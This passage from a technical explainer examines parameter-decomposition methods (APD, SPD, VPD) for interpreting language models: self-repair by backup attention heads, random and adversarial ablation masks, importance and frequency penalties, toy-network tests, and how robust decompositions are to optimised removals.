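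Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses followed a nearly straight line as the signal changed, whereas a backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. They conclude that the compensating parts counteract the signal in the same way before and after an ablation. The evidence comes mostly from one task, and they had selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold more widely.

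Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backups as dormant instead. They studied GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task that Li and Janson used. Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Removing all three changed that preference, measured as a logit margin, by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

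To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head with and without the three main heads in place, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. They also prove that examining components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

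The counterweight and dormant-backup explanations may differ less than they seem to. In the equation that Ahmad and colleagues fit, a part's contribution is a constant plus a slope times the strength of the main signal. If the constant is 1 and the slope is −1, the part contributes 0 at full signal and 1 at the neutral midpoint. It would look dormant in the intact model even though its contribution changes linearly with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit behave as counterweights.

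Rushing and Nanda note that some of the backups in this circuit do the main heads' job in other text, so they are not just spares, whichever account is right. Self-repair is widespread but far from universal. From informal observation, Rushing and Nanda also report that two common types of head, those that attend to the previous token and those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be self-repaired at all.

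### Whether the unused part comes apart from the used part

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an easy way to write a model's weights as a sum in which each prompt needs only one piece. For every prompt in a dataset, they create a piece that produces the right output on that prompt by itself, then add one final piece that makes the total equal the original weights. On each prompt, all the other pieces can be removed together without changing the output. But the pieces form a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the model works. The construction fails if the other pieces must be removable in any combination, because a remaining piece made for another prompt would generally spoil the output. The third premise is thus a strong claim that the model's own weights contain parts that do not interfere with one another when they are idle.

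Superposition is the most direct challenge to the idea that a language model has removable pieces, because idle pieces with overlapping read directions still respond a little. How much this matters depends on whether the small responses add up. Two random unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.036 in magnitude, compared with 1 for identical vectors. Suppose 1,000 idle pieces each respond to an activation vector with a strength of 0.036 and write the result in a random direction. Each contributes about 0.0013 in magnitude along the direction a later piece reads. Since the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 0.04, compared with 1 for a fully active piece that writes in that direction. A later neuron that responds only to larger inputs would filter this out.

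Bushnaq and colleagues reply along these lines, setting aside the one-sided removals discussed earlier. Their reply is sound if the interference is uncorrelated. Training gives some reason to expect this, since interference that regularly distorted predictions would raise the loss. But nobody designed these directions to be random, and related facts may well overlap in related ways. The size of the interference in a trained language model has to be measured.

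Pieces can also affect one another when they feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this in the up-projection matrices. For each pair of pieces, they multiplied how strongly the two connect to the same neurons by how often both are important and have large activations at the same position. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below a piece's score with itself. Many high scores came from pairs within the same component or from a few pieces that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which they take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't capture how much an interaction changes the output.

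Another objection is that a model may spread a piece of knowledge so widely that no small part of the weights holds it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarizes research that suggests otherwise. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories, in which a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights supply the associated content. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported "knowledge neurons" responsible for individual facts, and Meng and colleagues located and edited facts.

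A fact spread over many weights or neurons can still be removable, as Braun and colleagues argued with the example "The sky is blue". Even a single rank-one piece of the up-projection matrix generally changes all 2.4 million weights, though 3,840 numbers are enough to specify it. A fact is harder to remove when it has no piece of its own. A model might produce "Paris" by combining pieces for "French", "capital city" and "starts with P", all of which also serve many other answers. Deleting any of them would then damage other knowledge. Yet all three could still be removed on a prompt that uses none of them. If facts are stored this way, removable pieces can still exist, but there won't be one for each fact.

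Some computation may never be idle. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that are active on nearly all inputs. The argument from unrelated complexity doesn't apply to these pieces, because it depends on knowledge that is rarely needed. The more of a model's computation is common to all prompts, the less there is to remove. The third premise is still unproven, though the measurements of idle neurons make it a reasonable assumption.

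### Whether training can find the pieces

Training might be unable to find a good decomposition even if one exists. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example based on a toy construction that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and those within a group share the same origin or target neurons, so they add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight pieces would therefore need one piece per input, just as a decomposition into 64 would. Minimizing only the number of important pieces does not favor separating the circuits within a group, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently needed pieces.

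Training also has to learn when each piece matters, which can depend on more than the piece's own input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager". A predictor that uses only a piece's own input has to assign both occurrences of "bank" the same importance if that input is the same at both. Christensen and Riggs therefore based each prediction on the whole sequence.

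Parameter decomposition has recovered the right answer in several toy networks where researchers knew it in advance. Christensen and Riggs used SPD to find the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a small transformer trained for that purpose. They also applied it to part of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that they did not check the result against the most damaging removals. The evidence for a complete language model comes from the 67-million-parameter model, where the causal importance network predicts that the average token needs about 2 percent of the live pieces. This supports the fourth premise only as far as removal tests confirm the network's predictions.

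## Learning which pieces can be removed, with random ablations

In APD, Braun and colleagues ranked the pieces on each batch of inputs by gradient attribution, rather than with a network that predicted importance. They added the *k* highest-ranked pieces together, ran the resulting network, and trained those pieces to bring its output closer to the original network's. A wrong ranking therefore caused lasting errors in what the pieces learned. If the gradient underestimated a piece's importance, as it does behind a saturated softmax, APD left that piece out and trained others to perform its function.

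Researchers also had to choose *k* without knowing how many pieces the network needed. If *k* is 30 but the inputs in a batch contain only 25 features, five extra pieces take part, and training spreads the computation over them. Braun and colleagues blamed this effect for much of the error in one of their toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that a piece outside the top *k* for a batch also received no training signal from that batch, so training couldn't correct a mistaken ranking.

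Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed APD and, when announcing it, named replacing the attributions with trained masks as the first improvement to make. It is less clear how much of APD's fragility came from the gradients. In the discussion below the announcement, one of the developers reported that the team had also tried ablating pieces one by one, mostly on a small hand-built network, and had noticed little difference. The team expected gradients to fail on larger networks or other architectures. SPD dropped both the gradients and the top-*k* rule, so its better results don't show which had done more harm.

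SPD trains a predictor of how far each piece can be removed, removes the pieces by that much, and checks the output. Goodfire compares this to Jenga, where players try to pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it, although SPD removes many pieces at once.

### One training step

VPD kept this procedure and added to it. For the 67-million-parameter model, the part of a training step that uses random masks goes as follows:

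1. The original model processes 64 sequences of 512 tokens. The training program stores the output probabilities and the activation vectors that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. From these vectors, the causal importance network predicts an importance *g* for every piece at every token position, about 1.3 billion values in all.
3. For each value, the program draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.
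4. It calculates the mask, m = g + (1 − g) × r.
5. It multiplies each piece by its mask and adds the pieces up into new matrices. The remainder Δ gets a random mask too.
6. The model processes the same text with the new matrices, and the program measures the KL divergence from the stored output. This is the stochastic reconstruction loss.
7. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the causal importance network together to reduce this loss and several penalties. The original weights stay fixed.

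For example, if *g* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the piece acts at 60 percent of its strength. Over many draws of *r*, the mask is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. If the importance *g* is 1, the mask is always 1.

Suppose the network wrongly predicts an importance of 0 for a piece that supplies "Paris" where the model needs it. The piece's mask then averages 0.5, the output changes and the loss rises. Gradient descent can respond by raising *g*, because the mask depends smoothly on it. With *r* at 0.5, raising *g* by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.05. Gradient descent can also reshape the pieces so that the removal does less damage. The method therefore changes the pieces until more of them can be removed, as well as measuring which ones can be. Even a piece with an importance of 0 almost always has a mask above 0, so it still receives corrections, unlike the pieces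 outside APD's top *k*.

Predicting too high an importance does not harm the output, so the stochastic reconstruction loss alone would let the network predict 1 for every piece. A penalty on the importances has to push them down.

The definition requires the output to hold for every possible choice of *r*, but each training step tries only one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that drawing several sets of masks per step made little difference to training. They covered many choices of *r* by training for 400,000 steps, on about 13 billion token positions, counting repeats.

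### What random draws miss

Repeated random draws are enough to expose simple mistakes. In the cancelling pair, one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. If both had an importance of 0, their masks would differ by a third on average, and the logit would shift by about 1. In the backup pair, the output is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two contributions. If both of those pieces had an importance of 0, their masks would add up to less than 1 on half of all draws. Either error would show up within a few training steps.

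Failures that require many pieces to shrink together are much rarer. Suppose there are ten copies of a mechanism instead of two, all with an importance of 0, and the output is again capped at 1. Their masks add up to 5 on average, and the chance that they add up to less than 1 is 1 in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 1 in 3.6 million. The output therefore stays at 1 on nearly every draw, while the penalty for a nonzero importance applies on every draw. Training would probably give all ten copies an importance close to 0, even though removing all ten would eliminate the output.

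The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real decomposition. When there are thousands of unimportant pieces, their masks average very close to 0.5 on every draw. Random masks therefore almost never test the most obvious case, in which all the unimportant pieces are completely removed. They also rarely produce the one-sided removals described earlier, in which only the pieces that push a logit upward disappear. VPD therefore adds adversarial masks, which an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

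### Why the importances are not the masks

Bushnaq and colleagues also run a simpler test that multiplies each piece by its importance, with no random numbers. They use it to monitor training but leave it out of the loss because, they write, including it would make nearly perfect reconstruction trivial without showing that the pieces capture any more of the model's computation.

Suppose a piece pushes the output toward "Paris" on every prompt, and the causal importance network predicts 1 for it when "Paris" is the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the importances were used directly as masks, the piece would seem to work perfectly, but the knowledge of when to say "Paris" would be in the causal importance network, not in the model's weights. Random masks prevent this because a piece with an importance of 0 gets a random mask value from 0 to 1. On a recipe prompt, the piece therefore pushes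 the output toward "Paris" by a random amount, and the loss stays high until the piece itself stops affecting the output on such prompts.

A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement raised this kind of worry, suggesting that learned masks might find mechanisms that the model doesn't have. The team replied that an inactive piece must leave the output unchanged at every strength between on and off, so the masks can't do any useful computation. If so, the network that predicts the importances can be arbitrarily powerful. But this holds only as far as the tests cover the possible combinations, and random draws check some combinations far more often than others.

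Random masks also reduce the effect of small errors in the predicted importances. Training tends to push importances slightly below their ideal values. If an importance of 0.95 were used directly as the mask, the piece would always lose 5 percent of its strength and would have to grow to compensate. When 0.95 is only the lower limit for a random mask, the piece can still act at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a reason the shrinkage seems to have little influence on SPD's results.

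### Different masks for different tokens and matrices

The model needs different knowledge at different points in a text. If all 512 tokens in a sequence shared one set of masks, a piece that mattered at one token would have to stay at all of them. A varied text could then need far more than the roughly 2 percent of live pieces that an average token needs. Apollo Research had already expected transformers to need a separate choice of pieces at each token position.

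SPD tested masks in two ways at every step, first in all the matrices together and then in one matrix at a time, with the others left whole. Masking all the matrices makes the result noisy, because thousands of small disturbances reach the output and hide the effect of any one piece. Masking a single matrix gives a clearer signal but can't reveal problems that involve several matrices. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the two tests together worked better than either alone. But the second test needs a separate run of the model for each matrix, which would mean 24 extra runs per step for their language model.

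VPD replaces both tests with one. At each token position, the program picks a random number from 1 to 24, chooses that many matrices at random and masks only those. On average it masks 12 or 13. Over many steps, this covers single matrices, the full set and sets of sizes in between, and each step needs one run.

### The price of keeping a piece

The importance penalty sums |g|^p over all pieces and averages the total over token positions. The exponent *p* determines which importances the penalty reduces most. At p = 2, lowering an importance from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.19, while lowering one from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.01. At p = 0.4, the first change reduces it by about 0.04 and the second by about 0.40. A high exponent therefore mainly shrinks large importances and leaves many small ones above zero. With a low exponent, small importances are pushed to zero, and the penalty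 comes closer to counting how many pieces the model needs.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the count, but training is easier with a high exponent, so they lower *p* steadily from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run.

For the backup pair, the final exponent favours keeping one copy whole, as noted earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues don't work through this case, but their formula shows how the costs change with the exponent:

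| Exponent | Keep one copy whole (1 and 0) | Half-keep both (0.5 and 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.4 | 1 | about 1.52 |

Early in training, the penalty is lower when the copies share the importance. The exponent falls below 1 after 62.5 percent of the run, or 250,000 steps, and from then on the penalty is lower when one copy has all the importance. By then the pieces have adapted to the earlier penalty, so training may not reach the arrangement with the lower penalty.

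At p = 2, the penalty favors sharing only when either copy is enough on its own. If training split a single necessary piece into two halves, the output would need both halves in full. Each would have an importance of 1, so the penalty would double at any exponent. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is why SPD produced sparse results even with exponents above 1.

### Separating circuits that share a piece

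The importance penalty does not push training to separate two unrelated circuits that share a piece, as the toy construction with 64 circuits showed. Suppose in one batch the model needs circuit A at eight token positions and circuit B at eight others. A combined piece is important 16 times, and two separate pieces are important eight times each, so the penalty is the same.

VPD's frequency penalty breaks the tie by making each use of a piece more expensive when the piece has many uses. If a piece has an importance of 1 at *n* positions in the batch and 0 elsewhere, its cost is

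n × log₂(1 + n)

before averaging over the positions. The combined piece costs 16 × log₂ 17, or about 65.4. The two separate pieces cost 2 × 8 × log₂ 9, or about 50.7, so splitting them is cheaper.

The frequency penalty considerably raises the total penalty per use for common pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied the importance penalty by 0.0002 and the frequency penalty by 0.0001. With these settings, a piece needed at only one position in a batch adds a penalty of 0.0003 for that use. A piece needed at all 32,768 positions adds about 0.0017 per use, nearly six times as much.

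Their theoretical reason for the logarithm is that an error in a frequently used piece does harm at many positions, so describing that piece accurately enough takes more digits. But they say they chose the formula largely by trial and error. They also report that when the frequency penalty is too small, fewer pieces tend to remain, each with several functions.

The penalty may have an unwanted side effect when knowledge is duplicated. Suppose instead that A and B are two copies of the same mechanism in different layers, and that 16 positions need it. Keeping A at all 16 positions gives a penalty of 65.4, while keeping A at eight and B at the other eight gives 50.7. If the causal importance network can find a consistent way to divide the positions, the lower penalty encourages it to do so during training. Each copy would then have an importance of 0 on half of the prompts that use the knowledge,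 and someone who looked at only one copy would underestimate how often the model relies on that knowledge.

### The network that predicts importance

In SPD, every piece had its own small predictor, usually with 16 hidden neurons. Its only input was the piece's dot product with the activation vector. This takes little compute, but that input can't always be enough to predict importance. The +5 piece described earlier is unimportant only because the −9 piece keeps the neuron off, and the +5 piece's own dot product doesn't show that.

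VPD uses one large predictor for all the pieces. At each token position it takes the activation vectors that enter all 24 matrices, scales them to a standard size and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. A transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048 processes these lists, and a final matrix turns the result into 38,912 values, one for each piece. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

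This transformer is bidirectional, meaning it uses later tokens as well as earlier ones. The language model can't, since it has to predict the later tokens. Seeing them helps the transformer because whether a piece matters at "France" can depend on whether the text goes on to use the capital's name, which the model's activations at "France" can't fully determine.

The predictor's dimensions imply about 539 million parameters, eight times the model's 67 million and about 19 times the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The pieces add another 121 million numbers. Training the decomposition took a quarter as many tokens as training the model, so the predictor alone, with eight times the parameters, required roughly twice as much computation to train as the model.

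Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger predictors. If the ratio of predictor size to model size stayed the same, a model with 7 billion parameters would need a predictor with about 56 billion. The ratio may not have to stay the same, and they explored the predictor's size less than other settings. Still, the compute required is a serious obstacle to using the method on the models that people deploy.

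The predictor's importance values are also estimates. It generalizes from the removals in its training without measuring importance on the prompt itself, so it can be wrong about a new text. Before relying on an importance of 0 for a particular prompt, it is safer to remove the piece on that prompt and check.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest are versions of the network described earlier, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. A larger version compresses 40 features into ten dimensions. Each feature is present in 5 percent of the inputs, and the correct decomposition has one piece per feature.

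They also built harder versions with an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, in the middle of the network. These test for feature splitting, where a method divides the same computation more finely the more pieces it can use. An identity matrix of rank 2 needs two pieces, and both should be important on nearly every input.

Two scores compare each piece with the part of the original matrix it should match. The direction score is 1 if the two point the same way, and the length ratio is 1 if they have the same length. The APD scores come from Braun and colleagues.

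| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Both methods found the right directions in the first two networks, but APD's pieces were 7 to 11 percent too short. APD penalizes the size of its pieces to keep them simple, which may have shrunk them. SPD penalizes only the importances of its pieces. In the networks with an identity matrix, SPD found the expected number of pieces for that matrix, two in the smaller network and ten in the larger one.

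Another network takes in 100 numbers and should return x + ReLU(x) for each, but it has only 50 neurons, so it has to use each one for several inputs. SPD split the up-projection matrix into 100 pieces, one per input, each spread over several neurons. When the researchers switched on a single input, only the matching piece had high importance.

The number 100 is weak evidence because it was also the number of pieces they had allowed. The better evidence is that each piece used nearly the same neurons, with nearly the same strengths, as the original network did for that input.

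SPD split the down-projection matrix into 50 pieces that were important together on nearly all inputs, so they seem to form one large component. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of *k*. But they say they weren't sure of the correct answer beforehand, so for this matrix the experiment doesn't show that SPD recovered a known mechanism.

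The researchers also tested two networks with neurons spread over several layers. One had 100 inputs and two layers of 25 neurons each, and the other had 102 inputs and three layers of 17 neurons each. SPD again found components that each handled one input, now with pieces in every layer. This time the researchers had allowed 400 and 500 pieces per matrix, so the limit didn't determine how many SPD found. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers.

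The method also had weaknesses in these deeper networks. The results depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the pieces used the neurons slightly more strongly than the original network did, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also knew which pieces belonged together, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

In the network with 50 neurons, a weak importance penalty left many pieces important for the same input. A strong one pushed the importances well below 1 and split the down-projection matrix into roughly one piece per input, much as APD had done. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to SPD letting masks fall slightly below 0, which was meant to help training. The splitting largely disappeared once they stopped the masks at 0.

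That correction is reassuring about SPD's basic idea, but in that case the researchers could recognize a bad decomposition. For a language model, they have to judge the penalty by indirect signs, such as how much worse the output gets and how many pieces remain. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking whether the method finds it.

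Random masks were enough for many of these toy networks. When Bushnaq and colleagues turned to language models, they found failures that had not appeared in the toy networks, and concluded that they had underestimated how much the worst combinations of removals matter.

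## Testing the worst combinations of removals

Random masks measure how much the output changes on average across permitted removals, but an importance of 0 is meant to hold for every permitted removal. An average KL divergence of exactly zero would rule out harmful exceptions, because KL divergence can't be negative, but in practice the average is always above zero. A combination that comes up once in a million draws and raises the KL divergence by 20 adds only 0.00002 to the average, so gradient descent does very little to correct it.

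Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random masks alone, some permitted removals made the output a worse match for the original than random predictions would be. They also trained a control, a second decomposition of the same language model with identical settings but no adversarial masks. The version with adversarial masks predicted text much better than the control when the random number *r* in the mask formula was small, which means that the unimportant pieces were almost entirely removed. Removing everything a prompt doesn't need is also the first thing most people would try. The comparison covers only two runs, but it fits the earlier point that independent random draws almost never remove all the unimportant pieces at once.

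### Searching for harmful masks

An adversarial ablation uses the same mask formula as a random one, but an optimizer chooses the values of *r*. It uses gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, so that each step raises the KL divergence. To evaluate a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take a new batch of text and record the original model's output and the predicted importances.
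2. They give each piece a starting value of *r*, which all the texts in the batch share. The remainders Δ get values of their own.
3. They build the masked matrices, run the model and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
4. A backward pass calculates, for every *r* at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the divergence.
5. The optimizer moves each *r* in the direction that raises it. Any value that falls below 0 goes back to 0, and any value above 1 goes back to 1.
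6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times and report the final divergence.

A piece can have different masks on different texts even when the texts share *r*, because the search can only affect a piece where the causal importance network has marked it as at least partly removable.

Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so a long search on every training batch would take a lot of compute. During training, the optimizer instead updates *r* only three times per batch. Each of the 64 × 512 token slots in a batch has its own *r* for every piece, and these values carry over when new text fills the slots. With the settings Bushnaq and colleagues used, a typical update moves a value by about 0.01, so going from 0 to 1 takes about 33 batches. The values therefore reflect which removals did damage over dozens of texts.

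The adversarial and random losses count equally in training. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks because these prevent training from stalling early on and from doing worse on ordinary removals to do better on the worst ones. They consider the persistent search efficient but unprincipled, since training could trap the optimizer at a local maximum where it no longer finds harmful removals. The evaluation therefore restarts the search on each batch.

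A search that follows gradients can also miss failures. In the earlier example of ten copies of a mechanism whose combined output can't exceed 1, a small change to any copy's mask leaves the output at 1 on a typical draw, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimizer no direction to follow. Perfectly flat regions are probably rare in real networks, but a saturated softmax comes close. A low divergence after a search therefore doesn't rule out a harmful combination, although a high divergence proves that one exists.

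### Why all combinations have to work

The lookup table described earlier, with one made-up piece per training example, is the main argument for so demanding a requirement. A small version has a matrix that passes its two-number input on unchanged and just two training inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). To make a piece that gives the right output on A, one can use A as both the read direction and the write direction, and likewise for B. A leftover piece then makes the three add up to the original matrix. Suppose someone declares that only A's piece is important on input A, where the correct output is (1, 0):

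| Pieces kept on input A | Output |
| --- | --- |
| A's piece only | (1, 0) |
| All three | (1, 0) |
| A's piece and B's piece | (1.36, 0.48) |
| A's piece and the leftover | (0.64, −0.48) |

Removing both unimportant pieces gives the right output, but removing only one of them makes it wrong. An input that wasn't in the training data would have no piece.

Random masks are enough to reveal the problem in this example, because B's piece and the leftover cancel only if their masks are equal. The lookup table is therefore a reason to require that every combination work, but it doesn't show that an adversarial search is necessary. Attempts to explain single predictions provide better evidence for the search. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces behind one predicted word, they got 150 pieces with adversarial masks and six with neither adversarial nor random masks,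 and the six failed an adversarial test. They also report, without showing the results, that sets found with only random masks often seemed unfaithful to the model. They suspect that the same problem affects a large share of published work that uses masks to find small subnetworks, since most of it involves no adversarial search.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of different prompts. Suppose two prompts need 200 pieces each, with 120 in common, so together they need 280. On each prompt, the 80 pieces that only the other needs are unimportant. If the output stays right whichever unimportant pieces are kept, a network made of just these 280 pieces gives the right output on both prompts. By adding more prompts, researchers could explain everything the model does when it closes brackets, for example, and eventually the whole model. The made-up pieces in the table can't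 be combined this way, because a network made of A's piece and B's piece gets both inputs wrong, even though each piece alone explains its own input.

Neither random nor adversarial masks directly test whether explanations can be combined. When the explanations of two prompts are combined, the pieces that are unimportant on one prompt get a mask of 1 if the other prompt needs them and 0 otherwise. Random draws almost never produce that pattern, and nothing directs an adversarial search toward it. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, mainly because they don't know how much robustness this requires. One improvement they propose is to concentrate the search on groups of pieces that are important on other texts in the same batch, which would come much closer to testing whether explanations combine.

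### Allowing more pieces than the method needs

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for feature splitting on the language model, as they had on the toy networks with an identity matrix. They ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original allowance, or from about 19,500 to about 155,600 pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. The accuracy of the output and the number of pieces needed per token also stayed about the same. (The count is not comparable with the 9,972 live pieces mentioned earlier, because here a piece is in use if it activates at least once per million tokens.)

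They compared this with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Nearly all the units were in use, whether the transcoder had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

To see whether the extra units were fragments of old ones, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the units' output directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted two units as a match if their similarity was above 0.5. In a transcoder that imitates each layer separately, 57 percent of the live units in the small version had more than one match in the large version. When they compared the smallest VPD run with the largest, the figure was 2.7 percent.

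The steady count is good evidence, especially since VPD's frequency penalty favors splitting. The 2.7 percent is less convincing, because pieces that rarely match anything in another run will also rarely have two matches. VPD's pieces vary considerably between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values, a piece's best match had an average similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. Untrained pieces scored about 0.13, and transcoders trained to imitate each layer separately scored 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44 or lower.

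So the method finds a stable number of pieces across runs, but the pieces themselves differ. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, and suggest that a network may have many faithful decompositions. If so, a claim that a piece is unimportant on a prompt is relative to one decomposition, and another run might divide the same knowledge differently.

The number of pieces in use also stayed flat in the other decomposed models, including those decomposed with SPD, which has no adversarial masks. The capacity test therefore supports the any-combination requirement, but gives little evidence about whether the adversarial search adds anything to it.

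### Interference and the limits of strictness

One-sided removals, as in the earlier example of 100 unneeded facts, can make even a good decomposition fail the requirement. Suppose 1,000 circuits that a prompt doesn't use each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction, because the typical size of a sum of random contributions grows only with the square root of their number. But if an optimizer deletes only the negative ones, the rest add about 5 to the logit, which would give one of two otherwise tied tokens a probability of more than 99 percent.

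The gap between the typical and worst-case total interference widens as a model has more circuits. With 10,000 circuits, the typical total is 1 and the worst selection gives 50. Full strictness would then be harder to achieve in larger models, unless the interference from each circuit shrinks fast enough to compensate.

Something similar may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes that fool a neural network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be a major cause of them, or even the primary one. In its toy models, changing the amount of superposition controlled robustness, and adversarial training changed the superposition. If this is right, a network that relies heavily on superposition may have no decomposition that passes the strictest test. A failure would then come from how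 the network stores its circuits, not from a mistake in dividing them up.

Bushnaq and colleagues share *r* across a batch because of the interference problem, which they raise themselves. Someone who edits a model applies one set of masks to every text, so it matters much more whether a single set does damage on many texts than whether each text has some peculiar combination that would break it. With shared values, the search should find systematic faults and have little success exploiting noise.

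We can test this reply with the same arithmetic. Suppose the signs of the interference are random and independent on each of 128 texts, and the optimizer tries to raise the logit on all of them by choosing one set of circuits. Each circuit then pushes the logit up on about half the texts and down on the rest, so keeping it gains only the small difference between the upward and downward pushes.

| Unused circuits | Typical total | Worst selection for one text | Worst selection shared by 128 texts |
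| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 circuits, sharing reduces the worst push from 5 to about the size of ordinary interference. If the signs were the same on every text, the push would stay at 5, but that would be a systematic fault, which the test should penalize. The reply therefore works for 1,000 circuits. With 10,000, the optimizer can still find a selection 3.5 times as strong as ordinary interference, and halving that strength would take four times as many texts.

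Real interference is also unlikely to be independent across texts, since related texts produce related activations. Training does not share *r* within a batch, and the search avoids exploiting the noise in a single text only because *r* changes slowly while the texts change with every batch. One could separate noise from systematic faults directly by finding harmful masks on one batch and applying them unchanged to another. The effects of noise would mostly average out, but a systematic fault would do about as much damage as before.

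### How much searching the decomposition withstands

Bushnaq and colleagues measured robustness on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, with shared values of *r* and searches of different lengths. The last column of the table below converts each KL divergence into the share of a token's original probability that remains after the ablation, as a geometric average over tokens drawn from the original model's predictions.

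| Search steps | KL divergence | Share of probability that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 | 44 percent |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26 percent |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2 percent |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. The ablated model's divergence is still below that after 80 steps but far above it after 160, which is possible only if the model confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

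For comparison, random masks gave a divergence of 0.24 at the end of training and the persistent adversarial masks gave 0.57. Both figures come from masking only a random subset of the matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to a search of about 20 steps and not at all robust to one of 160 or more. They were surprised that the text the model generated after a 20-step search was not entirely nonsensical.

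The number of steps measures how hard the optimizer searched, not how much it removed. Every mask in these tests was within the permitted range, so the claim that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination is, taken literally, false for this decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces drastically changes the output. Goodfire writes in its plain-language summary that the procedure helps ensure that these pieces are "truly irrelevant", which reasonably describes the aim but is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

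The results still support the weaker claim that most combinations of removals not chosen to be harmful change the output only moderately, and that a short search does noticeably more damage without destroying the model's predictions. Part of the remaining damage may come from interference that sharing masks across texts did not average out, or from testing subcomponents separately when they belong to one component. It's hard to say how large that part is, but it would be surprising if noise peculiar to single texts explained a divergence of 40, because the optimizer had to find masks that did damage on average across 128 texts.

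Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would realistically perform and which texts those people care about. Incomplete robustness may not matter if harmful combinations are so rare that no planned edit is likely to include one, or if an edit causes problems on only a few texts.

This standard is sensible for someone who picks pieces by hand or by a simple rule, such as removing everything related to biology. It is less reassuring when a program picks them by adjusting masks to improve a score, because the program searches the permitted removals and may settle on a combination that breaks the model's normal computation, as happened with the six-piece explanation. People who choose removals by optimization therefore need a more robust decomposition than people who choose them by hand.

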